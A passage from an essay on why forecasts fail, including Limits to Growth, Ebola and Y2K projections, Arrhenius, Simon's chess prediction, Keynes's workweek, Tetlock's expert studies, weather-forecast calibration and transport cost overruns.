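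Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. Simon refused, arguing that most of the trends measured conditions that can affect human welfare rather than welfare itself. He would have lost 11 of the 15. Many of the trends involved things that nobody buys or sells, such as carbon dioxide, global temperature and the number of species. When these get worse, no price rises to change people's behavior, so the damping feedback Simon relied on is weak or absent.

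Peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and decline, failed for much the same reason as Ehrlich's choice of metals. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, but it averaged $80. High prices later made it profitable to extract oil from American shale, and US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

### Whether *The Limits to Growth* predicted a collapse

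*The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working for the Club of Rome. One of its examples was chromium. Known reserves would last 420 years at the rate of use at the time. But if use grows by a share r each year, reserves that would last S years at constant use last only

(1/r) × ln(1 + rS)

years. At 2.6 percent growth, 420 years shrinks to 95. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, so even a huge discovery buys surprisingly little time.

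The weak point is the word "reserves", which means the deposits that miners have found and can extract at a profit, so reserves grow when the price rises or the technology improves. World3, the computer model behind the book, links population, capital, agriculture, pollution and a fixed stock of nonrenewable resources, but it has no prices. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reports that the model stopped tending toward collapse once modelers added innovation and substitution.

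The book's defenders reply that it never predicted a collapse. It presented 12 scenarios. In the "standard run", industry and population grow until resources run short, and then collapse. In a version with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Nebel, Kling and colleagues stress in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) that the original team said its scenarios were not predictions. Jonah Sinick, who reread the book for MIRI, took its main claim to be that a collapse by 2100 is likely if resource use keeps growing exponentially. He also noted that the book discusses substitution at length.

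The defenders are right on this point, but calling a projection conditional excuses only errors in its stated inputs. The absence of a price response is an assumption about how the economy works, so if that assumption is wrong, the projection is wrong even when its condition is met. The condition has mostly held so far, since world industry kept growing, but the claim about 2100 is still open.

Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) found that two scenarios fitted best, though the differences in fit were rarely large. Growth stops within about a decade in both scenarios, but only one ends in collapse.

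Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself, varying 35 of its parameters one at a time over many rounds to bring it closer to about 50 years of data on population, industry, food, pollution and other quantities. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with the standard run, although the fit for food and human welfare got worse. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later.

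Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, is sympathetic to the model but points out that the recalibrated version predicted a slump in industrial output by 2025 that did not happen. Warm blames data distorted by the pandemic. Raising the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes makes the model fit data on car production and moves the peak to about the present. But Warm concedes that three quite different values for the stock all fit the car data acceptably.

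Growth curves generally look alike until they are close to their limits, so fifty years of good agreement with the data during the growth phase is weak evidence about a decline that has not started. A modeler who can raise the estimated stock whenever the decline fails to arrive is no longer testing the model.

### American energy use in 2000

Missing feedbacks also caused errors in forecasts unrelated to collapse. In the 1960s and 1970s, dozens of studies forecast how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Craig and colleagues compared the forecasts with actual use, 103 exajoules (EJ), and found that almost all were too high.

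| Forecast | Year made | Forecast for 2000 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 EJ | 95% |
| The government's revision | 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists | 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

The 1972 forecast extended the growth of the previous two decades at 3.6 percent a year. That implies energy use of about 75 EJ in 1972, so a forecast of no change would have been 28 EJ too low, while the official forecast was 98 EJ too high.

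In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. At first Americans could do little except drive less and wait in line for gasoline. Over the next 20 years they replaced their cars, refrigerators and furnaces with more efficient ones, and energy use stopped growing in step with the economy. Although a forecast of trouble in 1974 would have been right, it was badly wrong to assume that energy use would keep pace with the economy until 2000.

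Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast after the first shock, and the prices they assumed turned out to be about right. Other researchers later found that models of this kind give the correct consumption for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models were based on estimates of how people had responded to prices in the past, and as in the Lucas critique, that response changed. New efficiency standards and better technology reduced energy use by more than prices alone would have.

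Forecasters who looked at what people used energy for did better. By the late 1970s, nearly every home in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning. The state's energy commission concluded that this source of demand could not grow much further, and correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. In 1976, the physicist Amory Lovins calculated how much energy the United States could save with better technology. His scenario for total use in 2000 was almost exactly right, but he was wrong about the sources. His scenario had renewable sources supplying 26 percent of the energy and nuclear power supplying none, but renewables supplied 7 percent and nuclear power 22 percent.

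Lovins meant his scenario to show what was possible, and one accurate total among dozens of studies could be luck. The air-conditioning argument is stronger evidence for reasoning from mechanisms, because the commission identified a limit that a trend line through past sales would not have shown. That argument could still have failed if people had built much larger houses.

Forecasters make the opposite error when they leave out an amplifying process. In the early 1980s, models of how industrial chlorine compounds damage the ozone layer projected losses of a few percent over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was already gone. The loss was so large because ice clouds there speed up the destruction through reactions the models did not include.

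### Ebola and the projection without intervention

In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by January 20, 2015, if nobody did more to stop the epidemic and people did not change their behavior. They estimated that the true number would be 1.4 million, because many cases went unreported. By the end of the epidemic in 2016, all the affected countries together had reported about 28,600 cases.

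Comparing 1.4 million with 28,600 is slightly unfair, because only the first number includes unreported cases. But the two countries had reported roughly 19,000 cases by the January date, so even the projection without a correction for unreported cases was too high by a factor of 29.

Such a large error can come from a modest change in behavior. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and each infects 1.8 others. The eighth round of infection will produce 110,000 new patients. If people halve the risk by isolating the sick and burying the dead safely, each patient infects 0.9 others, and the eighth round produces 430.

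The modelers defended their projection by saying that it described an epidemic without intervention. This is true, and they had stated the condition clearly. They had also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited the spread. The projection was a sound way to show governments the value of a response.

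The projection was much less useful as a forecast. New cases in Liberia peaked at about the time it came out, before most of the foreign treatment units had opened. Frightened people had already begun to keep away from the sick and to accept safe burials. The projection unrealistically assumed that a disease that kills about half its victims would spread for four more months without anyone acting differently.

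A forecast from the base rate would also have been poor, because no earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded 425 cases and this one had already passed 6,000. The mechanism-based forecast was right that the epidemic was far larger than any before it, but its projected size was far too large because it left out the feedback.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some of the people who fought Ebola did so because of projections like the CDC's. Craig and colleagues observe that a forecast of trouble may fail because people act on it, which makes the failure a sign of success. But anyone who raised a false alarm can use the same defense.

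The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the hardest case to judge. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, and 0 − 65 = −65 a year later. Some forecasters expected wrong bills and late pension payments, and others expected power cuts and a recession. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong.

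A quiet outcome after a large effort to prevent a disaster is almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was real, and that if it was, the repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing a disaster. If it was not real, a quiet New Year was certain. The quiet New Year then lowers the probability that the danger was real only from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 percent.

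Places that did little to prepare are much more informative. If they had only a 20 percent chance of avoiding harm from a real danger, and they were fine, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 17 percent. Skeptics about Y2K point out that Russia, Italy and many small businesses prepared late or hardly at all and had few serious problems. Defenders answer that these places depended less on old custom-written software, and that suppliers had already corrected many of the products they used. Both points are fair and make the comparison weaker than the calculation suggests, but it still counts against the forecasts of general breakdown.

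One can also check whether the cause existed and was already doing harm, as Y2K date errors were. In the late 1990s some shops' card terminals crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and programmers found and repaired date errors in banking and pension systems. A few errors got through, including one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in early 2000 and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs therefore prevented many errors of this kind. There is much less evidence that they kept electricity grids from collapsing, because poorly prepared grids kept running too.

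The evidence that the danger was real is stronger for Ebola. Cases had been doubling every few weeks, and they fell at different times in different places as behavior and treatment changed. But the timing in Liberia suggests that local people contributed more to the decline than the foreign treatment units that opened later.

This defense does little for the forecasts of scarcity. Nebel and colleagues write that the world largely ignored the warnings in *The Limits to Growth*, so those warnings can hardly have postponed the collapse. Ehrlich could point to the new wheat and the efforts to spread it, but he had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

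## Right about the direction, wrong about the timing or the form

A forecaster whose predicted disaster has not happened can also say that it is still coming, and sometimes this is true. Svante Arrhenius and Herbert Simon each predicted the right direction but the wrong date. John Maynard Keynes was roughly right about how rich people would become but wrong about what they would do with the money.

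### Why dates are harder than directions

Anyone who knows that a quantity is growing can forecast its direction. A date takes more. If the growth is exponential,

arrival time = ln(threshold / present level) / growth rate

The threshold is the level at which the event happens, such as the computing power a machine needs for some task. Forecasters can often measure the present level and the growth rate, but have only a vague idea of the threshold. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and the threshold is somewhere between 10 and 10,000 times the present level. That range covers a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, or 20 years of growth. Even if the forecaster knows everything else exactly, the event could come anywhere from about 7 to 27 years from now.

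| Doubling time | Uncertainty in the date if the threshold is uncertain by a factor of 10 | By a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 17 years | 56 years | 169 years |

Errors in the growth rate can also change the timing without changing the direction. If the threshold is exactly 1,000 times the present level, but a doubling could take from 18 months to three years, the event is between 15 and 30 years away.

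### Arrhenius and the growth of coal burning

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first model of how carbon dioxide affects the temperature of the ground. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) cites estimates that the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations, all based on an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the Moon. Arrhenius found that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, which climate scientists still accept. He first put that amount at 5 to 6 °C, then at 4 °C in *Worlds in the Making* (Arrhenius, 1908). The modern best estimate is about 3 °C.

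His dates were much worse. His colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that a year of coal burning raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth, and Arrhenius estimated that the ocean would absorb five sixths of that. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), he thought a large rise would take perhaps 3,000 years if industry kept burning fuel at the 1896 rate. By 1908 he expected a noticeable change within a few centuries.

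A footnote in the 1908 book contains the numbers for a better forecast. The world burned 510 million tons of coal in 1890 and 890 million in 1904, a growth rate of 4 percent a year. Arrhenius now put the yearly addition at one seven-hundredth of the carbon dioxide in the air, before the ocean took its share. From these figures one can calculate how long a doubling would take:

| | Burning stays at the 1904 rate | Burning grows 4% a year |
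|---|---|---|
| The ocean absorbs five sixths | 4,200 years | about 130 years |
| The ocean absorbs nothing | 700 years | about 85 years |

Ocean uptake makes the wait six times longer if burning stays constant, but adds only about 45 years (ln(6)/0.04) if burning grows by 4% a year. Uptake was the most uncertain number in the calculation, yet it mattered far less than the growth rate, which Arrhenius had printed at the bottom of the page.

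Carbon dioxide is now about 45 percent above its 1904 level. Constant burning would have taken roughly 1,900 years to add that much, and burning that grew 4 percent a year would have done so by about 2012. The second estimate is close because two errors partly cancel. Emissions grew more slowly than 4 percent a year, but much more of the gas stayed in the air than Arrhenius thought.

Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages and mentioned future warming only in passing. Guy Callendar, an English engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had already begun, but he too mentioned future warming only in passing. He knew that industry was emitting far more carbon dioxide than in Arrhenius's day, yet he still thought a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air was far off.

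Arrhenius also expected warming to be good, bringing "more equable and better climates" and larger harvests. He told an audience in Stockholm that their distant descendants would live "under a warmer sky". His wrong date probably contributed to this optimism, since four degrees over 3,000 years is 0.13 °C a century, slow enough for farmers and coastal towns to adapt without much trouble. The chemist Walther Nernst imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the planet. As MIRI points out, people who acted on Arrhenius's forecast by burning more coal would probably have done harm, even though his physics was good.

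### A chess champion within ten years

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, announced in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He based the forecast on the speed of research and on what computers could already do. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his examples: one computer designed small electric motors, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess.

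IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast took forty years to come true. If computing power was the only obstacle and doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years and about a million-fold in forty. By the arrival-time formula, Simon would then have underestimated the computing power required by a factor of about 33,000, though the wait was only four times as long as he predicted.

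The form was also different. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell were working on heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program search selectively, as a human player does. Deep Blue used plenty of chess knowledge, but it won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, quotes a history of the field according to which the first AI researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who took a computer champion as a sign that general machine intelligence was close would have drawn the wrong conclusion in 1997.

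Simon made three other ten-year predictions in the same talk. He said that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and that a computer would write music that critics valued. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote his third prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The theorem came about as late as the chess champion, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra that a program solved in 1996. The prediction about psychology is so loosely worded that whether it came true depends on how strictly one reads it.

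In 1998 a computer scientist asked Simon by email where he had published the chess forecast. Simon replied, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He has a point about the direction, since many people in 1957 doubted that a machine could ever play chess that well. But he also forecast that it would happen "within ten years", and the same reasons would presumably have led him to the same date.

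Forecasts of fusion power have missed their dates by even more. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 2022 an experiment in California became the first to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, and no fusion plant supplies a power grid yet.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression was beginning, Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which implied growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year per person. Income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States. A forecast that the slump would continue, or that incomes would stay the same, would have been far less accurate.

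Keynes also expected people to work about fifteen hours a week, and even that mainly because they would feel lost with nothing to do. British full-time workers averaged about 47 hours a week at the time and now average about 37.

Workers could have afforded the shorter week. If an hour of work produces six times as much as in 1930, someone who cuts back from 47 hours to 15 still earns 6 × 15/47, or 1.9 times the old income. Most people preferred to keep working and earn more. Keynes had assumed that their needs would be satisfied. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be better off than their neighbors. He admitted that this desire might be insatiable but gave it little weight. Higher pay also means that workers lose more income for each hour they take off.

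People did take some of the gain as free time, but mostly by staying at school longer, having more paid holidays and spending many more years in retirement. Keynes was right that work would take up a smaller share of people's lifetimes, though he expected a much larger fall.

### Faster chips without faster clocks

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and for decades each generation of chips had a faster clock. Intel's fastest processor went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to more than 1,000 in 2000. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell 10-gigahertz (10,000-megahertz) chips by the end of the decade. If speed doubled every two years, the arrival-time formula gives a date of about 2007. In October 2004 Intel canceled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and the fastest desktop processors today reach only about 6 gigahertz.

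Heat was the reason. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

When engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 percent smaller, its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the clock can run 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many transistors fit into the same area. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value, each transistor uses half as much power and the chip gets no hotter. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, each smaller, faster transistor would have used as much power as the one it replaced, so every new generation would have produced twice as much heat in the same area.

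Transistors still kept shrinking. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million of them, and the largest chips now have more than 100 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecast that computers would become much more powerful came true, but programmers who expected the next chip to speed up an old program were often disappointed, because they first had to divide the work among several processors.

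This failure came more from extrapolation than from the mechanism. People who followed the physics could foresee the problem. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior engineer at Intel, warned that if the trend continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per square centimeter as a nuclear reactor.

### Wiener and the unemployed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. In 1950 he wrote that this unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke." In a 1949 letter to the union leader Walter Reuther, he had guessed that the situation would become critical within ten to twenty years.

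American unemployment, which had reached about 25 percent in 1933, never averaged more than 7 percent in any year from 1950 to 1970. Yet machines did take over much factory work, and manufacturing's share of American jobs outside farming fell from almost a third in the early 1950s to less than a tenth today. Wiener was right that machines would replace these workers, but he left out a damping feedback. When machines make shirts cheaper, buyers have money left over for other things, and other people find work providing them. This kept the total number of jobs growing, although it did little for a 55-year-old shirtmaker who had been replaced.

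Jonah Sinick, who looked into the case for MIRI, concluded that Wiener's forecast was naive even for its time. Wiener held strong views, seems to have changed them little as evidence came in, and relied on one big idea, like Tetlock's hedgehogs. Sinick acknowledged that the unemployment might still come. If it did, Wiener would have been right about the direction but at least half a century too early, and a young machinist who left the trade in 1950 because of his warning would have reached retirement age before it came true.

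### The excuses experts give

Tetlock went back to the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* when their forecasts fell due and asked how they interpreted the results. Some of those who had been wrong said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had interfered, or that only the timing was off and the forecast would still come true. Others said they had been almost right. Some who had expected hard-line communists to keep control of the Soviet Union said the coup attempt of August 1991 might have succeeded with better organizers. Some who had expected Quebec to leave Canada pointed to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

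Any of these explanations can be correct, and the Quebec vote really was close. But experts used them so unevenly that they are suspicious as a group. Those whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had almost been wrong, though there must have been about as many close calls among the successes as among the failures. In a 1999 article on several such episodes, Tetlock reported that experts who had been at least 80 percent sure were right only about 45 percent of the time, which is too large a gap for bad luck and bad timing to explain.

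He also measured how much the experts learned. Before the outcome, they estimated how likely each result would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Bayes' rule uses these estimates to calculate how much they should later change their minds. If an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory, and the actual result was four times as likely under the rival theory, the expert's confidence should drop to 50 percent. Among experts whose forecasts had failed, foxes moved 59 percent of the required distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. In this example, the fox would end up at 62 percent and the hedgehog at 74.

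### When "early" is a fair defense

The argument for giving partial credit to a forecast that came true late runs as follows:

1. The forecaster named a cause, and that cause was really at work.
2. The event came about through that cause.
3. The date was wrong because of something nobody could have known well at the time.
4. A forecast that meets these conditions shows more understanding than one that simply fails, so it deserves some credit.

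The last step seems right, but most cases run into trouble on the earlier ones.

Arrhenius was right about the cause, since carbon dioxide from coal is warming the planet much as he calculated. His error about the date is hard to excuse, because his own footnote mentioned the growth of coal burning. Simon's is easier to excuse, because nobody in 1957 knew how much computing power championship chess would take. But Simon was less accurate about the cause, since the champion that finally appeared relied less on heuristics than he had expected.

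Uncertainty about the threshold can excuse Simon's theory, but not his confident date. If nobody could have known the threshold, he couldn't either, and he should have said that the champion might take anywhere from ten to fifty years.

Forecasters should also get credit for predictions that come true late only up to a point, because many things happen eventually whether or not anyone understood their causes. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has a 33 percent chance of happening within 20 years and an 87 percent chance within a century. Someone who predicts a stock market crash or a war and can wait indefinitely will nearly always be "right but early". The fair comparison is with the base rate over the whole period, including the extra years.

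A forecaster who is merely early should also become less sure as time passes without the event. Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance that an event will happen within ten years, with each year equally likely, and a 10 percent chance that it never will. After five years without the event, the chance that it will happen by the deadline is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. After nine years it is 47 percent. A forecaster who is still 90 percent sure in the ninth year has moved the deadline without saying so, and if the deadline can keep moving forever, no outcome could count against the forecast.

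How much a timing error matters depends on what people would have done with the forecast. Suppose a town is warned that the sea will flood it in ten years, but the flood comes in twenty. A sea wall costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage. Building it ten years too soon costs about $34 million in interest at 3 percent, so the town is still far better off building it. Now suppose an investor hears that house prices will crash in ten years, and makes a bet that costs 5 percent of the stake each year and returns 30 percent when the crash comes. If the investor starts four years before the predicted date and the crash comes ten years late, the premiums add up to 70 percent, and the investor loses money even though prices did crash.

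The same is true of errors of form. In 1930, Keynes correctly predicted that his readers' grandchildren would be rich, but wrongly predicted that they would work fifteen hours a week. A family that saved less because of his forecast would not have regretted it, but a town that built theaters and parks for people with that much free time would have built too many.

### Tests to set in advance

Most of these arguments would be shorter if forecasters settled a few things beforehand. The simplest is a range of dates with a probability for each, such as a 10 percent chance by 1967, 50 percent by 1985 and 90 percent by 2010. A forecaster can then acknowledge that the threshold is unknown and still set a year after which the forecast has failed.

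Interim data can show that a forecast is wrong long before its final date. Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week by 2030. If weekly hours had fallen steadily from 47 in 1930, they would have reached 31 by 1980. Full-time workers still worked about 40 hours that year, so readers already had good reason to doubt his forecast.

Chess had an even better indicator in players' numerical ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. In 1967, when Simon's ten years were up, the best program was rated roughly 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. By 1983 the best was rated about 2,250, the level of a master. A straight line through those two points reaches 2,800, about the level of the world champion, in 1995. Two points chosen with hindsight are weak evidence, but a forecaster in 1983 could have drawn that line without knowing about the threshold in computing power,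 because the ratings measured progress toward the goal directly.

Forecasters should also state the conditions a forecast depends on and how the result would change if each failed. Keynes assumed no important wars or increase in population. Both happened, which his defenders could use to excuse the forecast, but the fifteen-hour week failed for a reason his conditions did not cover. Wars and population growth would have upset the forecast mainly by making people poorer, and incomes still rose as much as he had said.

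## Incentives and how quickly forecasters learn they were wrong

When people credit good forecasts to good incentives, they may mean that the forecaster gains by being accurate, or that errors come to light soon enough for the forecaster to learn from them. A weather forecaster who predicts a dry Tuesday finds out on Tuesday whether the forecast was right. Keynes died in 1946, 84 years before his forecast of a fifteen-hour week fell due, so he could not learn from its failure.

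Forecasters can have an incentive to be accurate without getting useful feedback, and vice versa. A builder who quotes $20,000 for a kitchen learns within weeks that it cost $30,000, but will quote low again if low quotes win jobs. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a doctor in the early twentieth century who had the incentive but got misleading feedback. He tried to spot which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands and infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so he wrongly concluded that he could spot the disease early.

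### When experience teaches

Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the good snap judgments of fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied how expert judgment goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, such as signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and the expert must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Experienced nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein think there are almost no reliable cues for predicting the prices of individual stocks or long-range politics, so practice doesn't help with either.

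Overconfident forecasters can discover their error much sooner when they get feedback quickly. Suppose a forecaster claims to be 80 percent sure each time but is right only 60 percent of the time. In 16 forecasts, someone who was right 80 percent of the time would get about 13 right, with a standard deviation of 1.6. This forecaster will get about 10, which is low enough to raise serious doubts about the claim. Collecting this evidence takes just over two weeks for someone who forecasts the next day every day, but 25 years for someone who makes one ten-year forecast a year.

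Experts can also get good feedback on one task and almost none on another. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters do better with ordinary rain than with hail. They suggest that financial analysts gain confidence from short-term tasks, where they see their results, and carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

Feedback matters most to forecasters who have to judge the strength of a cause intuitively, from experience, and less to those who can calculate their forecasts from a measured mechanism.

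### Why a 20 percent chance of rain meant 5 percent

Rain forecasters get some of the best feedback of any profession, yet commercial forecasts have overstated the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations. The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day almost 5,000 times, and it rained 5.5 percent of those times. Its same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were about right.

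Bickel and Kim suggest that the cause was the way the company produced its probabilities. Its forecasters set them only indirectly, by changing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to match. The software seems to have treated every chance below 30 percent as much the same. The popular explanation, which is plausible, is that viewers who get wet blame the forecaster, while viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing hardly notice.

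A larger study also makes a constant policy of exaggerating rain less likely. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from two later years. In the warmer half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts averaged 22.5 percent and it rained 21.8 percent of the time. Three to seven days ahead, its forecasts were too low. (The study did not cover same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been largest.)

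The Weather Channel is the clearer case of a forecaster bending forecasts to suit the audience. It avoided giving a 50 percent chance of rain because it believed viewers would think the forecaster had no idea. It rained only about 22 percent of the time, so a 50 percent forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy made the forecasts worse. Feedback could not correct this, because the company was avoiding the number on purpose.

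The government's National Weather Service did not need to keep viewers, but its forecasts were biased too. Its three-day-ahead forecasts for the warmer months gave an average 15.8 percent chance of rain, whereas it rained 21.9 percent of the time. Part of the gap arose because its website usually showed no figure for chances below 20 percent, and the researchers counted those blanks as zero, as most readers probably would.

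### Railways with half the expected passengers

Planners of large projects have more to gain from a particular answer than broadcasters do, and they wait much longer to see the result. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg collected forecasts for hundreds of transport projects and compared them with the outcomes. The averages in his *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) are:

| | Rail | Roads |
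|---|---|---|
| Actual construction cost compared with forecast | 45% higher | 20% higher |
| Actual traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Share of traffic forecasts off by more than 20% | 84% | 50% |

If a railway costs 45 percent more than forecast and carries 51 percent fewer passengers, its cost per passenger is about three times the forecast.

Either honest optimism or lying could produce such errors. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg rejects optimism as the main cause, partly because forecasters don't mention it when asked why their forecasts failed. He admits this is weak evidence, since people may not notice their own optimism. He also argues that honest forecasters would have learned, whereas cost overruns stayed about the same size for 70 years. But by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even honest planners might not improve, because a metro can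 take ten years to build and its planners may never forecast another one.

Interviews are more direct evidence. Flyvbjerg cites two studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters and managers talked about deliberately misleading estimates. In the American study, planners told Martin Wachs that they had changed their figures under pressure from superiors or politicians. These accounts show that some estimates are deliberately misleading, but not how often this happens.

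Some overruns would occur even if every estimate were honest. Suppose ten cities each plan a metro that will cost $1 billion, and engineers' estimates are typically off by $200 million in either direction. If the government funds the city with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about $690 million on average, and the true cost will be 45 percent higher. Governments rarely choose this mechanically, so selection probably explains only part of the overruns. Other critics, such as the construction researcher Peter Love, object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early budgets, so some of them reflect later changes to what was built.

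The difference between rail and road traffic forecasts is harder to explain without incentives. Both look years ahead and use similar models, but the rail forecasts were mostly too high, which helps to win funding. Rail planners often have to show high passenger numbers to get a grant, while existing congestion is enough to justify widening a road. The comparison is imperfect because predicting how many drivers will switch to a new train is also harder than predicting traffic on a widened road. But that difficulty better explains why the errors were large than why nearly all of them were in the same direction.

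Before the American housing crash of 2008, forecasters had bad incentives and got feedback late. Lenders sold their mortgages to investors, and banks paid the agencies that rated the bonds backed by them, so people at every stage earned more by expecting few defaults. House prices had not fallen nationwide in decades, and the errors became clear only when the losses were already enormous.

### Old assumptions in new models

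Forecasters may also fail to use what they learn, even when they get timely feedback and have no reason to mislead. In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher reviewed decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended much more on a few core assumptions than on the method, and that forecasters often kept assumptions that events had already made outdated. He called this "assumption drag".

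Population forecasts are the clearest example. Demographers start with a census count of people at each age, subtract expected deaths, and add the births expected from women of each age. The method is sound, but American women had only a little over two children each in the 1930s, and forecasters expected birth rates to stay low and the population to level off well below 200 million. By the late 1950s the average was about 3.7 children, and the population passed 200 million in 1967. Because births are counted every year, forecasters could see the mistake before then.

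If Ascher is right, a recent forecast made with a simple method will often beat an older one from an elaborate model. His finding also implies that good measurement can only help so much. Demographers had measured nearly everything in their calculation accurately, but their one assumption about future behavior determined the result.

### What fame rewards

Tetlock found that the experts in his study whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Fame may have made them overconfident, but news producers also prefer guests with a clear and confident story, so hedgehogs may be more likely to become famous. In either case, experts who want to be on television gain little by giving an event a 60 percent chance.

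A spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang show this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) reports that this analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. As Kahneman and Tversky had argued, a forecaster who predicts extreme outcomes often enough to get several right will also get many wrong.

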